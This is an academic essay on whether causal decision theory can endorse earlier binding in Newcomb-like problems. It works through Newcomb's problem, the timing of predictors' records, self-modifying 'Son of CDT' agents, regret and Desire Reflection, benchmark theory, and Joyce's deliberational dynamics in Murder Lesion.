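# Causal Decision Theories That Claim to Endorse Earlier Binding

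## Causal choice, early binding and predictions already made

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Its chief rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about outcomes. The two theories rarely disagree in everyday life, because acts that bring about good outcomes also tend to be good signs of them. They disagree when somebody predicts a choice and acts on the prediction before the choice takes place.

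In such cases, a causal decision maker has good reason to commit itself before the predictor looks, but sees no gain in making or honouring a commitment afterwards. Several philosophers regard this asymmetry as a fault in the usual formulation of CDT. They have proposed causal theories on which, they claim, a rational agent passes up the smaller prize in Newcomb's problem, keeps its commitments or refuses extortion. Judging those claims requires attention to when each event happens and which events a commitment can still affect.

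### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced philosophers to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already predicted the choice, and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

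| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asks only that the reader have enormous confidence in the predictor. For the arithmetic, we will assume the predictor is 99% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers.

Among the formulations of CDT in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis's from 1981 is the easiest to work with:

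U(A) = Σ_K P(K) u(A, K)

A is an act, and each K is a dependency hypothesis: a full specification of how the outcomes the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. P(K) is the agent's probability for K, and u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if K holds. For an agent standing in front of the boxes only two dependency hypotheses matter. Either the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever the agent does. Write p for the probability that it is full, and count utility in dollars:

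U(one-box) = 1,000,000p

U(two-box) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets p at 1% and calculates an expected $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The gap is $1,000 for every other value of p too, so the predictor's accuracy plays no part in the calculation.

EDT puts the probability of K given the act in place of the plain probability of K:

V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) u(A, K)

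V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential agent therefore one-boxes, and would against any predictor with better than 50.05% accuracy. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) states the contrast between EDT and CDT in structural equations, which statisticians use for causal inference. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. Both expectations come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

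Carlsmith uses an example from Gary Drescher to show the appeal of two-boxing. Suppose the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box, and asks which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will always answer "both boxes", whatever is inside. Someone who dislikes that answer could switch to EDT, but EDT has problems too. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft on a website of explanatory articles, describes a parasite that makes infected people fonder of cats. Petting a cat that a vet has declared healthy cannot infect anyone, but it is evidence that one already carries the parasite, so an evidential agent won't pet the cat. This is why a theory that would one-box for causal reasons is attractive.

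### Binding before the predictor looks

Causal theorists can readily grant that a person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should prepare for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational, because the disposition, unlike the act, prompts a favourable prediction. Eric Barnes had reached much the same view in 1997. In a passage that a participant quotes in the LessWrong discussion *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*, Barnes says that taking both boxes is rational, but that rational agents will usually take one because they have rationally acquired the disposition to do so.

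Cultivating a disposition is one form of binding, which is any step that fixes one's choice in advance. Other forms include making a firm decision, using an outside device, and changing one's own decision rule. In Arbital's introduction, the outside device is an assistant with a gun, whom the causal agent pays to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the transparent box behind.

To see the exact effect of binding, suppose a designer builds an agent on Monday, the agent can bind itself on Wednesday, and it chooses between the boxes on Friday. The predictor collects its evidence about the agent, called the record, on either Tuesday or Thursday. In both versions, it predicts Friday's choice with 99% accuracy, even if the agent has bound itself. With a Tuesday record, the predictor can tell from the agent's state that day whether the agent will bind itself on Wednesday. Assume also that any binding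 holds and that an unbound causal agent takes both boxes.

With a Thursday record, the agent's calculation on Wednesday runs as follows:

U(bind to one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

U(stay unbound) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

The figures match the evidential ones for Friday, but they come from an orthodox causal calculation. On Wednesday the record does not yet exist, and the binding will help shape it, so the contents of the box depend causally on whether the agent binds itself. The agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the gunman.

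With a Tuesday record, the evidence is complete before the agent can do anything about it. Let r be the agent's probability on Wednesday that the forecast is, or will be, one-boxing:

U(bind to one-box) = 1,000,000r

U(stay unbound) = 1,000,000r + 1,000

Binding now costs the agent $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. This holds even if the agent is quite sure that the predictor has foreseen its Wednesday decision, whichever way it goes, because a forecast can match a decision without causally depending on it.

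In both cases, if binding causally raises the probability of a full box by δ, its value to the agent is 1,000,000δ − 1,000. δ is 0.98 for the Thursday record and zero for the Tuesday record. Binding breaks even when δ is 0.001, so the agent might well have enough reason to bind if the predictor relied mostly on old evidence but looked briefly at the agent again on Thursday.

The binding also has to hold if the agent later wants to undo it. By Friday the record is in the past on either version, and Arbital's agent would pay $100 to send the gunman away if the chance came as a surprise, even while believing that the predictor had foreseen this and left the box empty. Behavioural economists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the causal theorists Burgess and Joyce accept it as rational. The paper itself holds that a theory is a poor candidate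 for the norm of rational choice if, by its own standard, its followers should abandon it as soon as possible.

### The rule a causal agent would adopt

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent does not know which record the predictor will use, but can adopt a rule for Friday that takes the date of the record into account. The expected payoffs, by Wednesday's causal reckoning, are these:

| Rule for Friday | If the record is from Thursday | If the record is from Tuesday |
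|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 990,000 | 1,000,000r |
| Always two-box | 11,000 | 1,000,000r + 1,000 |
| One-box against Thursday records, two-box against Tuesday records | 990,000 | 1,000,000r + 1,000 |
| One-box against Tuesday records, two-box against Thursday records | 11,000 | 1,000,000r |

If w is the probability of a Thursday record, one-boxing only against Thursday records beats unconditional two-boxing by 979,000w and unconditional one-boxing by 1,000(1 − w). It is strictly the best rule available unless the agent is certain of the record's date. The general rule is to one-box against records made after the binding takes effect, here on Wednesday, and to two-box against earlier ones.

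Against predictions recorded on Tuesday, agents with this mixed rule would average $11,000, because the predictor nearly always foresees that they will take both boxes. Agents who always one-box would average $990,000. The causal agent knows these averages on Wednesday but leaves the difference out of its calculation, because it regards the difference as a correlation that its choice of rule cannot bring about. The two-boxer on Friday regards the wealth of one-boxers in the same way.

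Soares and Fallenstein (2015) state the result generally in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A CDT agent that can modify itself at time t will turn itself into one that always does what would have been best according to a causal calculation made at t. The modified agent will do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before t.

Their illustration uses a copy instead of a predictor. The agent can modify itself at t = 1, someone copies it at t = 2, both copies can modify themselves at t = 3, and they play a prisoner's dilemma at t = 4. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. At t = 1 the agent should make itself a cooperator, so that it gets 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, then at t = 3 it treats the other's probability of cooperating, q, as fixed, and compares an expected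 payoff of 2q from cooperating with 2q + 1 from defecting. Both copies reason this way, so neither changes and each gets 1.

### Yudkowsky's 7pm example and "Son of CDT"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, gave an early statement of the cutoff in the comments on his post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His example was a causal agent that rewrites itself at 7pm but still two-boxes against a predictor who saw its code a minute earlier. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), his own proposal, an agent chooses as though it controlled the logical output of the computation it embodies, and therefore any accurate prediction of that output. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, claimed that a causal decision maker would, given the option, choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. The example shows that this imitation does not extend to predictions based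 on the agent's code from before the rewrite.

A reader objected that a causal agent has no motive to write any such exception. By hypothesis, the predictor who reads the code at 6:59 knows that the agent will rewrite itself at 7:00. At 7:00 the agent is choosing between two programs, not between boxes. It can adopt TDT as it stands or TDT with an added clause for early records, and agents who adopt the plain version will find the million waiting for them.

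Yudkowsky answered that the clause is worth $1,000. Rewriting the code at 7:00 can't affect a predictor who read it at 6:59, so it can't change what is in the opaque box, and a program that also takes the transparent box gets $1,000 more. An agent that reasoned "but the predictor knows what I shall turn into" would be treating its choice of program as linked to the contents of the box without causing them. Such an agent is no longer following CDT, and would have one-boxed without rewriting its code.

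This seems right as an account of CDT, but it assumes, as the objector pointed out, that the agent can settle its successor's conduct case by case. If the agent instead has only two options on Wednesday, unconditional one-boxing or no change, it gains 979,000w from one-boxing against Thursday records and loses 1,000(1 − w) on Tuesday records, so it adopts the unconditional rule whenever w exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%. It then one-boxes against Tuesday records too, and will usually find them profitable. A causal agent can thus end up richer with coarse bindings to choose from than with fine ones, even though what it takes itself to influence hasn't changed. When a causal theory arrives at one-boxing, the result may therefore depend on which options the agent was given.

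Proponents of logical decision theory, the family to which TDT belongs, later coined the name "Son of CDT". Arbital's introduction moves the example to 7am and extends it to copies: the modified agent cooperates with a clone made after 7am and defects against one made before. In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment when the causal parent outputs the new code has "magical significance" for the new agent and for any agents it later builds. An unmodified causal agent fares worse, because each day there are more records it can no longer affect. Vladimir Nesov commented on Carlsmith's essay that self-modification prevents further losses but doesn't undo earlier ones.

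### Why the date of the record counts

The cutoff depends on when the predictor gets its information about the agent, not on when it makes its prediction. In Arbital's version, the agent modifies itself at 7am and the predictor makes its prediction at 9am. If the predictor uses a scan of the agent's brain from 8am, the agent at 7am counts the prediction among the things it can affect. If the scan is from 6am, the agent does not, even though the prediction still comes two hours after the modification and the predictor still correctly anticipates the agent it will meet.

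The two cases differ in their causal structure. With the 8am scan, the modification affects the scan, the scan affects the prediction, and the prediction determines what goes into the box. With the 6am scan, the agent's earlier state causes both the scan and the modification, and the modification does not affect the prediction. Making the prediction later does not change this if it still relies on the earlier scan. If a predictor took its record on Tuesday but waited until Friday morning to make the forecast, binding on Wednesday would still have cost $1,000.

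The same point applies to causal models with a variable for the agent's decision theory. Sjölander includes such a variable, and in his treatment of Newcomb's problem an arrow runs from it to the prediction. The arrow is correct for the theory the agent held when the predictor took the record. A change of theory on Wednesday can affect the prediction this way only if the predictor takes the record afterwards. Someone who argues that a causal agent would build an unconditional one-boxer because such a successor earns more may be assuming that the predictor takes a new record of the successor, which would make this a case with a Thursday record.

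A participant in *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough* proposed a variant that resembles the Tuesday version of Newcomb's problem but differs in what the predictor rewards. In the variant, the predictor rewards an agent for having been a one-boxer a year ago, whatever it is now, so an agent that was a two-boxer then and has since reformed gets nothing for one-boxing today. In the Tuesday version, the predictor is trying to predict Friday's act and uses the Tuesday record only as evidence. That is why one-boxers do so well there, and why a theory that reaches back past the cutoff would have something to gain.

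Binding sooner helps only up to a point. If the agent could bind itself on Monday evening, the binding could affect Tuesday's records, but not a copy of the code the agent started with on Monday morning. Soares and Fallenstein observe that anyone with access to an agent's original source code can place it in a problem that began in its causal past, and an extortionist could take advantage of this. Changing one's mind through argument has the same limit. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay described two believers in CDT who talk their way to a better decision rule. They would one-box only against records made after their conversation, even if the predictor had foreseen how it would end.

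*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) contrasts CDT's recommendation with the ex ante optimal policy, the one that does best when assessed before the decision problem begins, with predictions allowed to vary with the policy. In Newcomb's problem that policy is to one-box. There is no cutoff from this standpoint, because Tuesday and Thursday both lie ahead and it makes no difference which day the record dates from. An agent on Wednesday does not occupy this standpoint, so a causal theorist must give it a causal reason to act as if it did. Suppose the agent first adopts one of the improved causal theories on Wednesday, when the predictor already has a record from Tuesday. Does the theory give the agent a reason to leave the $1,000 behind on Friday, which would remove the cutoff, or does it only move the cutoff to an earlier day by supposing that the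 agent had bound itself before Tuesday?

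## The standard causal view and the appeal to regret

The orthodox causal reply is that neither is necessary. On this view, the cutoff is correct because it marks when the agent loses its influence over the opaque box. Some philosophers add that a rational agent avoids foreseeable regret. The best-known regret principles favour two-boxing, even though one-boxers usually get the million.

### Why two-boxers are not rich

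One-boxers often taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper (1978) give the classic answer in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. By that test she should take both boxes, and if a skilled predictor richly rewards people he expects to choose irrationally, rational people will end up poorer.

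David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), endorses this moral but prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the one-boxer's choice does not cause the reward. Two-boxers never turned down a million dollars, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, and $1,000 was the most they could get.

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops the reply through a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe protests that Erica had more money in front of her, an answer that Gallow traces to Lewis and to James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. A fair comparison would give both players the same opportunities. To make one, Gallow calculates what an agent would earn on average by doing A when facing the boxes that people who do B tend to face:

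U(A | B) = Σ_K P(K | B) u(A, K)

With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the averages are:

| | Facing one-boxers' boxes (99% full) | Facing two-boxers' boxes (1% full) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

When Erica compares $990,000 with $11,000, she varies both the act and the opportunities. Chloe holds the opportunities fixed by comparing acts within a column, where taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more.

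The best case for the cutoff comes from the same table. If the record will date from Thursday, binding on Wednesday moves the agent from the bottom right of the table to the top left, which improves its opportunities. If the record dates from Tuesday, the agent is already in one column or the other, and binding only moves it from the lower row to the upper one, which pays less in both columns. Gallow's two-boxer concludes that rationality goes with creating wealth over the long run, rather than with having it. By that standard, the time of binding matters because binding can improve the agent's opportunities only if it happens before the record is made.

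Gibbard and Harper also describe a case that is awkward for many one-boxers. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the left box if it predicts that the player will take only that box. In Gallow's version, Fred sees the million and leaves the $1,000 behind. Erica, whose own left box was empty, agrees that Fred was foolish, yet Fred is richer than she is. She answers that winnings are comparable only between people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and Fred had different evidence. This answer is available to an evidential theorist but not to someone who one-boxes because it is the ex ante optimal policy, since that standard favours Fred's policy in the transparent game.

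Lewis did not expect to convert anyone. He would have liked to show that a predictor can reward irrationality whatever the true theory of rationality is, but he found that evidential theorists can consistently deny this. Suppose the predictor promises to fill the box when he expects the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. If that choice is one-boxing, the promise makes one-boxing excellent evidence of a million, and therefore evidentially rational, and the same goes for two-boxing. If the two choices tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never fills the box. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so they do not tie. The predictor cannot keep this promise, so an evidential agent can't expect a rich reward for acting irrationally by its own standards. Lewis called the result a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that the taunt does not settle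 whether CDT is adequate.

### Piaf's maxim and Desire Reflection

An appeal to regret promises a way out of the standoff, since it tests a theory against the agent's own later preferences. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, takes his maxim from Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien": a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. His formal version, Desire Reflection, is modelled on a principle about belief that Bas van Fraassen proposed. Where Des_t(X) is how desirable the agent finds X at time t, all things considered, and t1 is earlier than t2,

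Des_t1(X) = E_t1(Des_t2(X))

The agent's present desire for X should equal its present expectation of its later desire for X. This principle allows tastes to change. Someone who likes bananas today and will like oranges tomorrow can satisfy it, as long as she doesn't now want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that in the morning she will want an orange. A person who violates it may pay 10 cents today to switch an order from juice to coffee and another 10 cents tomorrow to switch it back.

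Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids violations that result merely from updating on evidence. He argues that you should trust a better-informed future self just as you should trust a friend who started with your beliefs and utilities but has since learned more. You should follow such a friend's advice even if she could not tell you what she had learned.

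He then argues that EDT fails this test. In his small-stakes Newcomb problem, Mary can take only box A, which holds $10 or nothing, or take both A and box B, which holds $1. The predictor is 90% reliable, so the evidential expected value is $9 for taking only A and $2 for taking both. Mary types her choice into a computer, and before anyone acts on it she sees what is in the boxes. She does not entirely trust her memory of what she typed, so both choices still have positive probability for her. She now values taking both at $1 and taking only A at nothing if A is empty, or at $11 and $10 if A is full. She knew in advance that she would come to prefer taking both, whatever she saw.

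The reversal arises because EDT uses probabilities of outcomes conditional on acts, and the expected future values of these probabilities need not equal their present values. CDT uses unconditional probabilities of dependency hypotheses, and for a rational agent the expected future values of these do equal their present values. In Newcomb's problem an act and a dependency hypothesis together fix the payoff, so new information can change an act's value only by changing the probabilities of the hypotheses. The expected later value of each act therefore equals its present value. Arntzenius extends the result to chancy worlds, for information the agent could get before acting, so long as the hypotheses are detailed enough to fix the chances of each outcome.

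However, a causal agent facing a Thursday record does reverse its preference between Wednesday and Friday. It needs no new evidence to do so, so Weak Desire Reflection permits the change. The unrestricted principle arguably does not, if the desirability on Wednesday of one-boxing on Friday is the value of settling on it on Wednesday. But that would only support standing by Wednesday's choice when facing a Thursday record. With a Tuesday record, the causal agent prefers both boxes on Wednesday and on Friday, so there is no reversal.

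Arntzenius dismisses the taunt about riches with two examples. One is the transparent game, where he calls people like Fred insane. In the other, Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. The Red Sox bet pays more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose, so as an evidential agent she always backs the Red Sox, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal agent who ignores the announcements and backs the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents a game.

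The baseball case is weaker than it looks because Arntzenius assumes that the causal agent has no opinion about which bet he will place. If the agent knew that he was going to back the Yankees, he could infer from the announcement "you will lose" that the Yankees were going to lose, and he would want to switch. The example also doesn't count against one-boxing as such. Backing the Yankees every time is the ex ante optimal policy, just as one-boxing is, so someone who one-boxes for that reason wins money in both games.

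### A regret table for the boxes and for binding

Regret can be measured directly. The regret of an act in a given state is the amount by which it falls short of the best available act in that state:

r(A, K) = max_B u(B, K) − u(A, K)

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $0 | $0 |

One-boxing has an expected regret of $1,000 and two-boxing has none, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the states. An agent who minimises regret within states therefore takes both boxes.

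For the Wednesday choice with a Tuesday record the numbers are the same, with "bind" in place of "take only the opaque box" and "stay unbound" in place of "take both boxes". With a Thursday record the states have to be different, because on Wednesday the agent can still affect whether the box is full. What it can't affect is how the predictor would respond to each option. If the predictor's errors about bound and unbound agents are independent, the regrets are as follows:

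| Predictor's response | Probability | Regret if bound | Regret if unbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the box only if the agent binds itself | 0.9801 | $0 | $999,000 |
| Fills the box either way | 0.0099 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Leaves the box empty either way | 0.0099 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Fills the box only if the agent stays unbound | 0.0001 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Expected regret is about $120 for binding and about $979,120 for staying unbound. The difference is $979,000, exactly the gain that the ordinary causal calculation gave. This is no coincidence:

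Σ_K P(K) r(A, K) = Σ_K P(K) max_B u(B, K) − U(A)

The first term on the right is the same for every act, so minimising expected regret is equivalent to maximising causal expected utility and gives exactly the same dollar cutoff. The regret rule can give a different verdict only if the theorist changes the probabilities or what counts as a regret.

### Regret about the act, the missed binding and one's own type

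An agent that takes both boxes on Friday and finds $1,000 does not regret taking both, since it would have ended up with nothing if it had left the $1,000. It may still regret not having bound itself before Tuesday, or being the kind of agent whose box the predictor leaves empty. If either had been different, it could have ended up with almost a million dollars more.

Piaf's maxim concerns decisions, so it applies to a missed binding only if the agent had a chance to bind itself. If it passed up a chance on Monday evening, it could have foreseen the regret then, so the maxim gave it a reason to bind. By Wednesday the loss is the same whatever the agent does next, so that loss gives it no reason to prefer either option. If the agent never had a chance to bind, perhaps because it had not yet thought about predictors, it was unlucky but has no decision to regret. Whether the lack of a chance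 also excuses the agent's decision rule is a separate dispute.

Regret about one's type is harder to set aside, because the predictor responds to type. The two-boxer in the LessWrong post *Why one-box?* agrees that one-boxers are the better type to be, and that one should one-box if the prediction hasn't been made yet. But he credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. A commenter asks him to imagine that the predictor will spare his daughter's life instead of paying a million, and wonders why he would still care about decisions when his type is what saves her. The two-boxer replies that he can't control what type he was when the predictor looked, so the higher stakes make his position more painful but don't change his argument.

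*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which presents Derek Parfit's side of a dispute with David Gauthier, gives a clearer example of a type of agent one can regret being. A demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a low threshold. A rational victim can wish they had been less rational without having made a bad decision. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, makes the same distinction using a scene from Tolkien, in which Frodo wishes that the ring had not come to him and Gandalf answers that one can only decide what to do with the time one has. Wedgwood takes that "time" to be everything the agent cannot affect, and holds that wishing it were different is no part of deciding.

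Suppose a theorist counts regret about type anyway, and measures regret as the shortfall from $1,001,000, the best outcome in any state. Let p again be the probability that the box is full, when the agent does not condition on its act. The expected regrets are then:

| Regret measured from | With the same probabilities for both acts | With probabilities conditional on the act |
|---|---|---|
| The best act in the actual state | One-box: $1,000; two-box: $0 | One-box: $1,000; two-box: $0 |
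| The best outcome in any state | One-box: $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p); two-box: $1,000,000(1 − p) | One-box: $11,000; two-box: $990,000 |

Only the bottom right entry favours one-boxing. It also favours binding against a Tuesday record, which is past the cutoff. But its figures are just $1,001,000 minus each act's evidential value. A theorist who counts regret about type and weights it by what the act indicates has therefore adopted EDT, and so should also expect to stop petting healthy cats.

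### Benchmark theory and graded ratifiability

Some later theories use probabilities conditional on the act, while still comparing acts only within states. They are motivated by a problem for CDT that Andy Egan made prominent. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 if you are not a psychopath and −100 if you are, and not pressing is worth 0. You think you are very unlikely to be a psychopath, but you are almost certain that only a psychopath would press. According to standard CDT, you should press, but once you have decided to, you expect to die and wish you had decided otherwise. If you decide not to press, you also regret it, though less, because you then feel sure that pressing would be safe. Neither act is ratifiable, meaning that neither looks best if you suppose you have decided to perform it. Arntzenius responds by letting deliberation settle on intermediate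 probabilities for the two acts, while Joyce accepts that an agent may be sure to regret whatever it does.

Wedgwood instead gives each state a benchmark b(K), which in a choice between two acts is the average of their values in that state. The agent should maximise

Σ_K P(K | A) [u(A, K) − b(K)]

If pressing the button makes it certain that you are a psychopath, and not pressing makes it certain that you are not, pressing scores −50 and not pressing scores −5, so you should not press it. In both states of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing scores −500 and two-boxing scores +500, so the agent should take both boxes. Against a Tuesday record, binding likewise scores −500 and staying unbound scores +500. With a Thursday record, the predictor's possible responses are probabilistically independent of the agent's choice on Wednesday. Benchmark theory agrees with CDT whenever this independence holds,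 so the agent should bind itself.

Wedgwood accepts that ignoring differences between states can leave people with less money. In one of his examples, a predictor who expects you to choose the left box puts $100 in it and $120 in the right one. If she expects you to choose the right box, she puts $500 in it and $1,000 in the left one. With a near-perfect predictor, people who choose left get about $100 and people who choose right get about $500. Wedgwood recommends left because, if the prediction is correct, left yields only $20 less than the other box, whereas right yields $500 less. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

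The two-boxing verdict depends on more than the benchmark. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has a third option, taking neither box and getting nothing. If b(K) is the average over all three options, it is $667,000 when the box is full and about $333 when the box is empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing now scores about 329,667 and two-boxing 4,000, so adding a pointless option changes the verdict to one-boxing. Wedgwood noticed that terrible options can distort the average in this way, and he excludes every dominated option, meaning any option for which some other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. This excludes both taking neither box and one-boxing. With more than two options, this exclusion, rather than the averaging, guarantees two-boxing. Measuring regret from the best act avoids the difficulty, since a pointless option is never the best act.

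In David Barnett's graded ratifiability, ratifiability comes in degrees, so one unratifiable act can be better than another. A natural measure is how an act compares with its best rival, supposing the agent performs it. If the agent one-boxes, taking both would have been better by $1,000. If it two-boxes, no other act would have been better, so two-boxing is fully ratifiable, as is staying unbound against a Tuesday record. Gallow reaches a similar result in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* by separating good news about what nature has provided from good news about what an act improves. One-boxing brings $980,000 worth of news about what the predictor has provided, and the news that the agent is making itself $1,000 worse off.

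In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2023) objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always choose an option it knows to be its best. The objection does not help one-boxers, because an agent facing a Tuesday record knows that two-boxing is its best option whether the box is full or empty.

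## Joyce's deliberational causal decision theory

Benchmark theory and graded ratifiability deal with the psychopath button by changing the formula for evaluating acts. James Joyce keeps the causal formula but asks when an agent may act on the results. In his 2012 article *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, he argued that before acting, an agent should take account of what its own deliberation reveals about what it is likely to do. The agent could learn a lot this way in Newcomb's problem, because leaning towards taking only the opaque box is evidence that the box contains a million dollars.

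### Evaluating an act and acting on the evaluation

Egan took CDT to require the act with the best expected outcome according to the agent's initial views about the causal structure of the world. Joyce thinks this conflates how to rank acts with when to act on the ranking. His principle of Current Evaluation covers only the ranking. Under this principle, an agent at each time t should assign each act A the value U_t(A), calculated by Lewis's causal formula from the agent's current probabilities P_t.

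Under the principle of Full Information, the agent may act on these values only once its probabilities incorporate all the available evidence relevant to what its acts are likely to cause.

Evidence about the agent's own preferences can be relevant in this way. If she expects to act on her preferences and notices that she currently prefers an act, she has reason to think she is more likely to perform it. If performing it would also be a sign of how it will turn out, she must reevaluate it. In slides for the talk *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) adds a condition called Belief in Rationality. The agent should act on an evaluation only if she can consistently be confident that she will do what it ranks highest. An act that looks best only while she is unlikely to perform it fails this condition.

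### Murder Lesion

Joyce applies these principles to Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases. You have a gun aimed at King Alfred and would like him dead, but he will have you tortured if you shoot and miss. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and also makes their hands shake, so that they miss. Joyce's 2012 utilities are as follows:

| | You have the lesion | You lack the lesion |
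|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

You begin with a probability of 0.2 that you have the lesion, so

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

Refraining is worth 0, and on Egan's reading CDT therefore requires you to shoot. Egan thinks that this is plainly irrational.

To follow the deliberation further, we need to know how strongly shooting indicates the lesion. Suppose that 80% of people with the lesion would shoot in your position, and 10% of people without it. Your initial probability of shooting is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and by Bayes' theorem

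P(lesion | shoot) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3

P(lesion | refrain) = 0.04 / 0.76 = 1/19

If you became certain that you would shoot, the value of shooting would drop to 10 − 40 × 2/3, or about −16.7. It would rise to about 7.9 if you became certain that you would refrain, so neither act is ratifiable. Your starting point is also unsatisfactory by Joyce's standards, because you rank shooting first but think there is only a 24% chance that you will do it.

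### Where deliberation comes to rest

Joyce takes his model of deliberation from Brian Skyrms's 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. At each moment the agent has probabilities for its own acts, and these give its overall situation, the status quo, an expected value:

U_t(status quo) = Σ_A P_t(A) U_t(A)

A rule for revising the probabilities "seeks the good" if it raises the probability only of acts that are better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts. Joyce's example of such a rule, for positive utilities, is

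P_t+1(A) = P_t(A) × U_t(A) / U_t(status quo)

To apply it to Murder Lesion, we can add 40 to every utility, which makes them all positive without changing their order. The first step raises the probability of shooting from 0.24 to about 0.249. That raises the probability of the lesion from 0.2 to about 0.206, and on the original scale the value of shooting falls from 2 to about 1.78. You still prefer to shoot, so the probability of shooting rises again, and this goes on until shooting and refraining are equally good:

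10 − 40 P(lesion) = 0, so P(lesion) = 1/4

Let s be the probability of shooting at that point. If the probability of the lesion given each act stays fixed throughout,

(2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s) = 1/4

s = 9/28 ≈ 0.32

If you start out more inclined to shoot than this, shooting looks worse than refraining, so its probability falls. A rule that adjusts the probability in large steps may overshoot and swing back and forth, but Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that it will still settle if the steps shrink suitably.

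The figure of 0.32 assumes what Joyce calls free updating, in which you treat your inclination to shoot as a new fact about yourself and revise your view of how the lesion affects you. By the end, you think you would have about an 86% chance of shooting with the lesion and a 14% chance without it. In constrained updating, you keep the original 80% and 10%, on the grounds that the lesion affects you as it would anyone else, and the probability of shooting at equilibrium is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. Either way, the probability of the lesion is 1/4 and you are indifferent between the acts.

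In Joyce's 2009 version of the case, which has different numbers, free updating leaves you 60% likely to shoot and constrained updating leaves you 40% likely to. Joyce connects free updating with a libertarian view of free will and constrained updating with a compatibilist one. He favours constrained updating in Murder Lesion, but admits that he has no principled argument for ruling out free updating.

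### Mixed decisions and foreseeable regret

Arntzenius reaches the same equilibrium, but he regards being 32% confident that you will shoot as a decision in its own right, a mixed decision to shoot with probability 0.32. Making this decision does not change your probabilities, so it gives you no reason to wish you had decided otherwise. It therefore appears to satisfy Piaf's maxim. He also says that an ideally rational person would be at equilibrium all along, and that the story about deliberation merely helps us see that one exists.

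For Joyce, the equilibrium probabilities measure how strongly your motives pull you towards each act. Since the two acts have the same expected utility, you may do either, and you settle on one by "picking", his term for selecting one of several equally good acts by a process that does not respond to differences in their utility. Joyce accepts that once you pick shooting and see that you are going through with it, you will expect to miss and will wish you had refrained. If no act is ratifiable, a rule against choosing what you know you will regret would forbid every act. A weaker rule that forbids such a choice only when some alternative would bring no regret would permit both acts.

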